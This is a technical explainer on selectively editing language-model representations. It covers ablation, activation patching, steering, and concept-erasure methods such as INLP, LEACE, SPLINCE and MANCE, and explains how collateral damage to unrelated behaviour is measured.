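# Removing or editing one part of a language model's internal representation without damaging the rest

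## What is being edited, and what counts as damage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers that carry many kinds of information at once, including the text's language, subject and tone, and facts relevant to it. Researchers can change one kind of information, for example by erasing a concept such as gender, strengthening or weakening a behaviour such as flattery, overwriting a single fact, or switching off a block of the network that holds knowledge of a subject. Some do this to find out what a component does, and others to remove a bias or a dangerous skill from the model.

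An edit's on-target effect is the change it causes in the behaviour the researcher meant to change, and its collateral damage is any change it causes in behaviour the researcher meant to leave alone. A selective edit has a large on-target effect and little collateral damage.

How selective an edit can be depends partly on how the network stores information. A channel is any part of a network that a researcher treats as carrying one kind of information, such as a direction, a feature, a stream, a memory table, or a set of weights. Two kinds of information are entangled when they share directions or weights, so that changing one changes the other. Ordinary networks entangle a great deal of information. Some newer designs and training methods give each kind its own vectors or weights, in the hope that edits will be more selective. Experiments can test whether this works only if they measure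 the damage well, which is often the harder part.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. Each layer then adds to the vector at every token position. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later work builds on the account of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

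Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which copy information from the vectors at earlier positions into the current one. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on the current position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains in its account of the architecture. Both parts read from the stream, compute something, and add the result back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out the rescaling that most transformers apply before each part:

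h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a change at layer 10 reaches every layer above and, through the attention heads, later tokens as well. The stream is also crowded, even though it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single head works with only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads could easily write to separate parts of the space without interacting. But Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway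 up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1, and they can pass their results to later layers only through the stream.

### Why concepts share directions

Researchers usually assume that a network represents a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in this space. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and a later layer can compute this strength with a dot product. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to store more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

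In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition on a small scale by training tiny networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. The cosine of the angle between neighbours in a regular pentagon is 0.31, and between any other two corners it is −0.81, so no two features are at right angles. The features therefore interfere with each other: when one is active, the others appear to be slightly active too. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

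*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a trained, though very small, language model. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, then multiplied out its matrices to measure how strongly each token directly promotes each possible next token. The token "IN" most strongly promoted "utions", which never follows it in the training text. This connection only does harm, though other paths through the network usually outweigh it. The paper attributes it to the narrow stream, in which thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions. Writing out all such connections separately turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Each stored parameter therefore serves many connections, and no edit to the original weights can remove exactly one of them.

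*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between overlapping features. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the network has to determine which. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to distinguish this from one feature at double strength. Toy networks tolerate alternating interference far better, so features that never occur together are the best candidates for overlapping. Removing a feature may therefore cause damage in texts unrelated to it, where an editor may not think to check.

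Estimated directions can also overlap because the concepts appear together in the data. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes this in image models, where directions for "beard" and "mustache" are close even when researchers fit each one separately. A high cosine similarity may therefore reflect the data used to estimate the directions as much as how the network stores the concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express the residual stream as a much longer list of features that are mostly off, are one attempt to separate concepts that the network stores in overlapping directions.

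### Ways to intervene

The common interventions differ in what they put in place of the original value, and so in the question they can answer.

| Intervention | Operation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Set a component's output to 0 | Does the behaviour survive without this output? |
| Mean ablation | Set the output to its average over a reference set of texts | Does the behaviour depend on what the output conveys about this particular text? |
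| Resample ablation | Insert the output from another text | As for mean ablation, but with a value that the network really produces |
| Projection | Replace h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1 | Does the behaviour depend on this one direction? |
| Activation patching | Copy an activation from a run on a chosen second text | Which component carries the difference between the two texts? |
| Steering | Replace h with h + αv | Can this direction push the behaviour up or down? |
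| Weight edit | Change the stored parameters | Can the network carry the change permanently, for every input? |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. If a head's output is normally close to some large value, zero is an unusual input for later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from replacing a component's output into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of the information the component conveyed about the text. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may resemble the output for a different text or be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream.

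Optimal ablation isolates the effect of deleting a component by replacing its output with the constant value that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. In tests on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So at a typical component, most of the harm measured by the older methods was spoofing, in which the replacement value itself disrupts later computation. Collateral damage reported from a zero ablation may therefore come mainly from inserting the zero.

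The choice between zeroing a component and replacing it with its mean does not always matter so much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Zeroing their activations lowered the score by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%, a difference within the spread between repeated runs. For weights, the mean is often close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged weight matrices both ways and found that replacing weights with the matrix's overall mean had almost the same effect as zeroing them, because that mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

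Activation patching can make a narrower change than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation disturbs all of these together. Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and if the model then answers "Paris", the copied activations carried the landmark information. Copying in each direction tests something different, and neither result implies the other. Inserting an activation from the altered prompt into the original run shows whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. Inserting an activation from the original run into the altered run shows whether it was sufficient.

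Backup heads are attention heads that take over a task when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating an important component can therefore make it look minor.

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream, whereas ablation removes part of what is there. A common method, contrastive activation addition, computes v by running the model on pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and averaging the differences between their activations. The strength α sets how much of v is added. Steering and ablation stop when the researcher switches them off, but a weight edit stays in the model and affects how it processes every text from then on.

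### A worked example

The arithmetic of projection shows how sharing turns into damage. Take two features with directions a and b, each of length 1, and let the cosine between them, which is a·b, be 0.6. Suppose the text contains the second feature at strength 1 and lacks the first. Then h = b, and a later layer that reads the second feature gets b·h = 1. Now project out the first:

h′ = h − (h·a)a = b − 0.6a

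The readout of the first feature is a·h′ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, as intended, but the readout of the second is b·h′ = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The edit removed more than a third of the second feature, even though the first feature never occurred in the text.

If the directions of two features have cosine ρ, removing the first direction leaves the second feature with 1 − ρ² of its strength. The same identity appears in the derivations of *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026). At cosine 0 the second feature loses nothing. At 0.1 it keeps 0.99 of its strength, at 0.3 it keeps 0.91, and at 0.9 it keeps only 0.19. If both features are present at strength 1 and their cosine is 0.6, the readout of the second starts at 1.6, because the first adds 0.6 to it. After the removal it falls to 0.64, the same value as when only the second feature is present.

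Steering along a with strength α shifts the readout of b by α times the cosine between a and b. The cosine is not squared, as it was for projection, so small overlaps have a larger effect. With a cosine of 0.1 and a strength of 3, steering shifts the readout by 0.3, while projection would reduce it by only 0.01 for the text above.

A more selective erasure can avoid some of this loss. For image models, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for the smallest change that brings one concept's readout to zero and holds the others fixed. In the example, the resulting vector is (b − 0.6a)/0.64, which reads 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, but is 1.25 times as long as the original. The method also protects only the concepts on the researcher's list, which cannot be complete under superposition. In the pentagon, any two readouts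 determine the whole two-dimensional vector, so nobody can remove one feature and leave the other four unchanged.

The example also simplifies real networks by assuming that a layer writes and reads a feature along the same direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost perpendicular unless the vectors have lengths near 1. The measured link between angle and damage is also weak. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on the others, which gave 1,176 comparisons. The rank correlation between the cosine between two behaviours' directions and the effect of one behaviour on the other was 0.29, or 0.04 when signs were ignored. A cosine can suggest where to look for damage, but measuring the damage requires running the edited model.

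### Three kinds of intact, and how to measure them

A claim that an edit leaves a model's meaning undamaged may mean that the model still writes fluent text, that it keeps its unrelated knowledge, such as chemistry after an edit about gender, or that it still uses the edited concept properly where the concept belongs. For example, an edit that stops a model from assuming that a nurse is a woman has done damage if the model can no longer choose "she" for a person whom the text has introduced as somebody's mother, even if its fluency and knowledge of chemistry are intact. This last kind of damage is the easiest to miss because general tests of fluency or knowledge hardly measure it.

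Fluency has the simplest measure, which is the model's loss on a test text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a rise of 0.01 nats means about 1% more perplexity, and a rise of 0.1 nats about 10.5%. Averages like these hide damage concentrated in a few tokens. If an edit cuts the probability of one correct token in every thousand from 0.9 to 0.006, the loss on that token rises by 5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats.

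KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. If the intact model gives token i the probability p(i) and the edited model gives it q(i), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the correct next token has probability 0.6 both before and after an edit, while two wrong tokens swap probabilities of 0.35 and 0.05. The loss does not change, but the divergence is 0.58 nats. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a drawback of this sensitivity, which is that the divergence also increases with harmless changes. It is most useful on prompts unrelated to the edit, where any change is unwelcome.

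Benchmark accuracy is the usual test of a model's knowledge and skill. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it changes only when an edit changes which answer the model ranks highest, so an edit can make the model much less confident in its answers without lowering its score.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same edit. Raj chose steering strengths that lowered scores on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks by no more than 3 percentage points, allowing for statistical error. At those strengths, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average. Scores on GSM8K, which the limit did not cover, fell by 10.24 points on average, although the decline exceeded statistical error in only 14 of the 56 settings. In free writing, some of the steered Llama 3.1 models produced text that had not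 ended after 4,096 tokens, a problem that multiple-choice tests cannot reveal because they don't require the model to finish a sentence.

### Why the target score is not enough

Suppose a model is edited to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject, and it then scores 25% on a test of that subject with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The edit may have removed the knowledge, but it could just as well have broken the model, since a model that produces noise would also score 25% on this test and on similar tests of every other subject.

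Measures that look more refined have the same problem. Researchers who use patching often track the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.01 on the Louvre prompt, and the reverse on the Colosseum prompt. The logit difference in favour of "Rome" is then −4.5 on the first prompt and +4.5 on the second. A patch that breaks the model, making every token equally likely, brings the difference to 0 and so appears to restore half of the Colosseum behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the probability of each answer separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the choice of measure and the method of corrupting a prompt can change how an experiment is interpreted.

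The standard control is to repeat the edit on a random part of equal size. If removing five random heads hurts performance as much as removing the five chosen ones, the choice of heads does not explain the damage. In the Llama experiment above, removing the five chosen heads lowered GSM8K scores by 40.6%, while removing five random heads lowered them by 5.99%, with a spread of about the same size. Removing the chosen heads lowered scores on general tasks by about 1%, so the damage to mathematics did not come from a general collapse.

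A control edit of "equal size" can be defined in several ways, and some make the control too easy to beat. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured cosines within about 0.02 of zero between random directions and a learned one in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. A random direction is a fair stand-in for one with no particular meaning, but it may also carry very little information of any kind, in which case removing it should not harm any behaviour. Raj therefore used three controls for steering: a random vector of equal length, a vector made from the same example pairs with the labels shuffled, and, most demanding, random vectors scaled to disturb the output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did, to within 10% in KL divergence. The learned vectors raised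 the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls were near zero.

Even if an edit clearly outperforms random vectors, that doesn't show what the edit changed. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of the same length under several answer formats. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answers and zero with the answers reversed. This would be hard to explain if the steering vectors had changed only the meaning of the answer.

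## Erasing one concept, such as gender, from hidden states

Concept erasure removes one kind of information from a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer, with the goal of leaving the rest unchanged. The usual test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. Researchers erase gender from each biography's vector, then check whether a classifier can still predict the profession. The two labels are correlated, so some of the information that identifies a nurse also identifies a woman, and erasing gender can easily remove information about profession too.

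### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from hidden states. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses linear probes to erase a concept. INLP trains a probe, projects the probe's direction out of every hidden state, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance.

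A successful probe shows that a layer contains a concept, but not that the model uses it. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing to test whether the model does. They erased a concept from one layer with INLP, ran the later layers on the edited vectors, and measured how much worse the model's word predictions became.

However, INLP removes many dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on BERT, an early Google model that predicts masked words, with part of speech as the concept. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Their own method removed 17 dimensions, did little damage before layer 8 and did the most at layer 11. The results therefore differ on where BERT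 relies on parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues argue that it is difficult to attribute an edit's effect to the concept when the edit removes hundreds of dimensions.

### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is designed to achieve linear guardedness. A set of vectors linearly guards a concept if, for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train language models, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every group defined by the concept has the same mean vector. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, and with a convex loss, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss. If the means are equal, the average outputs are too, so always guessing that average does at least as well as the predictor.

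Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- μ is the mean of all the vectors.
- W is the whitening matrix, the (pseudo)inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix Σ_XX. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.
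- P is an orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ contains the covariance of each coordinate with each concept label. It keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the concept.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening, after which the formula subtracts the result from x.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that P keeps at most one direction for a concept with two values. In the original space, this direction is the difference between the two group means. A probe usually finds a different direction, so INLP needs many rounds because each one leaves part of the difference between the means in place.

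Whitening affects how much LEACE subtracts from each vector. Suppose that women's and men's mean vectors differ by the same amount in two coordinates. Among people of the same gender, the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The first coordinate therefore predicts gender better, and LEACE subtracts 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second from both coordinates, with each measured from its mean. An orthogonal projection weights each by 0.5. For a biography at (0, 6), LEACE subtracts 0.6 from both coordinates, giving (−0.6, 5.4), while the orthogonal projection subtracts 3, giving (−3, 3). Both methods equalize the group means, but within each gender the mean squared distance that vectors move is almost three times as large with the orthogonal projection (5.0 against 1.8).

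If the vectors already have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, whitening changes nothing, and LEACE becomes an orthogonal projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model to delete a concept is this special case of LEACE.

On the Bias in Bios dataset, LEACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while the accuracy of BERT-based profession predictions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues measured bias as the gap, within a profession, between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the vectors with gender erased, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

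### What survives a linear erasure

The gap can return because LEACE equalizes the means of all women and all men, but not of women and men within one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this global condition with a stricter one that applies separately within each class of the task. Take 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and 100 men with the proportions reversed. After erasure, one coordinate could have these averages:

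| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The average is 0 for both women and men, so the condition holds. But among nurses, the men score 1.2 higher, so a classifier that labels everyone above 1 a nurse could recognize most of the male nurses and miss most of the female ones.

The guarantee also doesn't fully cover classifiers that apply a threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that groups with equal means can still rank differently on a linear score. If 90% of women score 1 on some coordinate, 10% score −9, and every man scores 0, both means are 0. If the groups are equally large, a threshold at 0.5 still classifies 95% of people correctly by gender.

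Nonlinear classifiers can recover much more. Suppose all women score 0 on a coordinate, half of the men score −1, and the other half score 1. The means are equal, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups completely. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured this kind of leakage in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased a concept from the layer halfway up each model, either with LEACE alone or by also removing the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most after LEACE. They then trained a small neural network to predict the concept. The table gives the network's average accuracy.

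| Concept | Always guessing the larger group | After LEACE | After also removing two variance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Differences in variance therefore explain nearly all the remaining leakage for sycophancy but less than a third for gender. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail the process that generated the data. In the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form.

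### Protecting information the task needs

LEACE minimizes the distance it moves the vectors, but a short move can still remove information that matters for a particular task. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint. Their method must bring the vectors' covariance with the concept z to zero and leave their covariance with a task label y exactly as it was:

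PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The method was originally named SPLICE, but later papers such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) call it SPLINCE. Its solution for centred vectors is P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW, where P is the whole editing matrix and W is the whitening matrix as before. The columns of U span the whitened directions that do not covary with the concept. The columns of V span the space that will contain the erased vectors, which must include the directions that covary with the task. If V equals U, the formula reduces to LEACE. If the concept and the task covary with the same whitened direction, no matrix can satisfy both constraints.

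The second constraint makes no difference in one common case, when a researcher trains a new linear classifier on the erased vectors without penalizing large weights. Holsteg and colleagues prove that SPLINCE and LEACE then lead to identical predictions. Both methods remove the same directions, and an invertible matrix turns one set of erased vectors into the other, so the new classifier can adjust to either. SPLINCE therefore cannot remove the within-profession leakage described above for such a classifier. The choice of method matters when the classifier has a penalty on its weights, or when the layers that use the vectors are frozen, as in a language model that nobody retrains.

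For the first of these cases, Holsteg and colleagues erased gender from BERT vectors and refitted a penalized classifier that identified professors. They made gender and profession increasingly correlated in the training data but kept them uncorrelated in the test data. As the correlation grew, the classifier retained more accuracy with SPLINCE than with LEACE, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

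For the frozen case, they edited the last layer of three of Meta's Llama models. Each profession in the prompts had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual gender score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They estimated how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she". A multiplier of 1 means the score has no influence.

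| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's influence, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE. In the two Llama 2 models, though, the factual influence rose to more than 50% above its original level, which is also an unintended change. The earlier worked example showed how such growth can happen, since removing one feature while holding an overlapping one fixed made the vector 25% longer. Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort vectors and sometimes fails in middle layers. They also have no theory of when it should beat LEACE.

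### MANCE

SPLINCE protects only the task that a researcher names, while MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) tries to protect unnamed concepts as well. Avitan and colleagues hypothesize that vectors from natural inputs lie near a manifold, a curved, lower-dimensional region of the space. If two edits erase the target equally well, the one that stays on this manifold should do less damage to everything else. As evidence for the manifold, they estimate that the vectors in their sycophancy data vary locally in only 34 to 53 dimensions, although the full spaces have hundreds or thousands.

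For a concept with two values, MANCE edits every vector over 60 rounds:

1. It trains a neural network probe on the current vectors, with a fresh probe every eighth round, and computes the gradient of the probe's output. This is the direction of movement that changes the prediction fastest.
2. It finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors and computes the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the manifold near that point.
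3. It projects the gradient onto these local directions and gives more weight to those in which the neighbours vary more. The result, scaled to length 1, is the edit direction û.
4. It replaces x with x − λ(x·û)û. It chooses λ separately for each vector, so that the vector moves by at most a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

The variant MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ applies both LEACE and the removal of the two variance directions.

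Avitan and colleagues compared the methods in 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine the 13 language models with three pairs of concepts, the first to erase and the second to preserve as a control: sycophancy and answer preference, gender and profession, and safety and helpfulness. The other 80 settings use vectors from the image model CLIP for photographs of celebrities. They cover 40 target attributes, such as whether the person is male, each with two sets of controls: the five attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated.

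Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained neural network probe for the erased concept, minus the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. Surgicality is the change in a probe's accuracy on the control concept. Because stronger erasure usually does more damage, the researchers set limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points on the loss of control accuracy. Among the rounds within each limit, they reported the one with leakage closest to zero. In the table, the first number is the average leakage in points across the text settings. The brackets show the number of settings where the method reached chance, out of those where it stayed within the limit.

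| Method | Limit of 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.8 (7 of 39) | 13.7 (8 of 39) | 13.6 (8 of 39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (23 of 38) | 1.0 (25 of 39) | 0.7 (29 of 39) | 0.6 (30 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (32 of 37) | 0.0 (34 of 38) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

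At the strictest limit, MANCE+ did slightly better than the full method, MANCE++, and stayed within the limit more often. At limits of 3 points and above, MANCE++ did clearly better. Gender was the hardest concept to erase because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ erased it to chance level in 3 of the 13 models at a limit of 1 point and in 12 at 5 points. Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, did so in none of the models at either limit. The paper's tables give different counts for how often Obliviator stayed within the 1-point limit (13 settings in one, all 39 in another), so the overall comparison with it is less certain.

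The image results are more mixed. With the most correlated controls and a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ reached chance on 15 of the 40 attributes, while INLP reached it on 26. INLP's count was still 26 at limits of 3 and 5 points, but MANCE++'s rose to 28 and then 33.

To test the hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues ran a version that followed the full gradient instead of projecting it onto the local directions. It left 5.7 to 10 points of leakage in the text settings and often exceeded the limits. But this version also dropped the cap on how far each vector could move, and used the average value of λ for all of them. The distance moved depends on λ multiplied by the vector's component along the edit direction, so an equal average λ does not ensure equal movement. Some of the projected version's advantage may therefore come from the cap and not from staying on the manifold.

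Two features of the evaluation also favour MANCE. The researchers chose the best round using the same test data on which they reported the results, which gives methods with many rounds an advantage over a one-step method such as LEACE. The probe that tests for leakage is smaller and trained for fewer steps than the one MANCE trains against (128 hidden units and 200 steps versus 512 and 800), so a stronger probe might find more leakage. Still, the fall in gender accuracy from 74.3% after LEACE to 53.9% after MANCE++ is far too large to come from choosing among noisy rounds.

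All of these results come from probes, which show that a classifier can still predict the profession from the erased vectors. They don't show whether a language model running on those vectors would still write fluent text. MANCE is also much slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes for one setting on a current graphics processor compared with under four seconds.

### When a behaviour survives ablation

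A behaviour can survive when researchers delete a direction that a running model was using, because later layers can compensate for the deletion. This is called self-repair. Researchers often conclude from a surviving behaviour that the model did not use the direction, and self-repair can make that conclusion wrong. The backup heads described earlier are one example. The rescaling before each layer can also compensate, without any backup component. For example, rescaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an edit first deletes the first coordinate, rescaling gives (0, 1), so the second coordinate is a quarter larger than it was without the edit. If both coordinates support the same answer, this increase restores part of the lost support. Attention heads can also copy the concept back from a position in the text that the edit did not cover.

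One response is to erase the concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the erased vectors to the second, fit LEACE again there, and continue through the remaining layers. The order matters because each edit changes the vectors in later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model could miss part of the concept. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older eraser that does not whiten the vectors raised the loss to 3.24, so using it would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

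Even LEACE probably exaggerates how much some models rely on part-of-speech information. In Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would score 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information cannot by itself make a model worse than having no context, so some of the damage must come from the frozen layers mishandling unfamiliar vectors.

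The inference can also fail because the deletion did not remove the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one recovers y exactly from the second coordinate. If later layers read the second copy, the behaviour survives even though the model depends on y. The behaviour collapses if they read the first copy instead, although y is still present in the layer. Neither result shows whether the model depends on y. In this example LEACE would remove both copies at once, because the group means differ along (1, 1).

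Jiang checked how often this happens in small models trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, composing permutations of three objects, and counting the nesting depth of brackets. The models were transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, each with four layers and 128-dimensional vectors, with four training runs for each combination of model and task. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the transformer's accuracy by about a third, but the new probe still scored 100%.

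Jiang then deleted all the directions that INLP finds, up to a limit of 100, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. On the bit and permutation tasks, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the model's advantage over chance. Deleting the whole INLP subspace removed between 78% and 98% of that advantage in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 3.9% for random subspaces. So the model did depend on the deleted directions in most of the cases where deleting only one had suggested it didn't.

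The exception was Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on the bit task, where the average loss was 46% and varied widely between runs. In one run, INLP removed 23 directions and brought the probe almost to chance, yet the model lost no accuracy. No other complete linear erasure in the small models left the behaviour intact. This run is therefore the experiment's best evidence that a model did not depend on the information in its layer, although a nonlinear copy of that information could have survived.

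Information was harder to erase from larger models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on the bit task and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. The models lost 71% and 89% of their advantage over chance, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were removed. But across both models and the bit and bracket tasks, the probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On the bracket task in the small models, INLP always reached the limit of 100 directions, and removing a random subspace of that size caused a 59% loss in the transformer. The comparison was clearer at 32 directions, where removing the INLP subspace caused an 83% loss and removing a random one caused a 4% loss.

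INLP's tendency to remove too much also affects these results. The bit task has only two answers, so LEACE could make them linearly unreadable by removing one direction, while INLP removed an average of 66 to 100 directions, depending on the architecture. Random subspaces are a weak control, for the reason given earlier, so some of the large losses may come from INLP deleting other information along with the answer.

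## Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's hidden states instead of removing one, has side effects too. Most studies check for them with a few general benchmarks. In 2026, one group measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changed dozens of others, and another derived a steering method meant to change as little else as possible.

### Making a steering vector and choosing its strength

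Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more cheerfully. Using the contrastive method described earlier, they take the average hidden state for prompts that call for a cheerful answer and subtract the average for matching prompts that call for a gloomy one, giving v = μ₊ − μ₋. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts, but any consistent difference between the two groups stays in v. If the cheerful prompts are also more informal, steering with v will make the model more informal too.

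Adding αv has little effect if the strength α is small, and ruins the text if α is large. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and turns a single vector for the context into logits with one matrix. In this model, steering changes the probability of each next token z as follows:

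p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) × e^(α·m(z))

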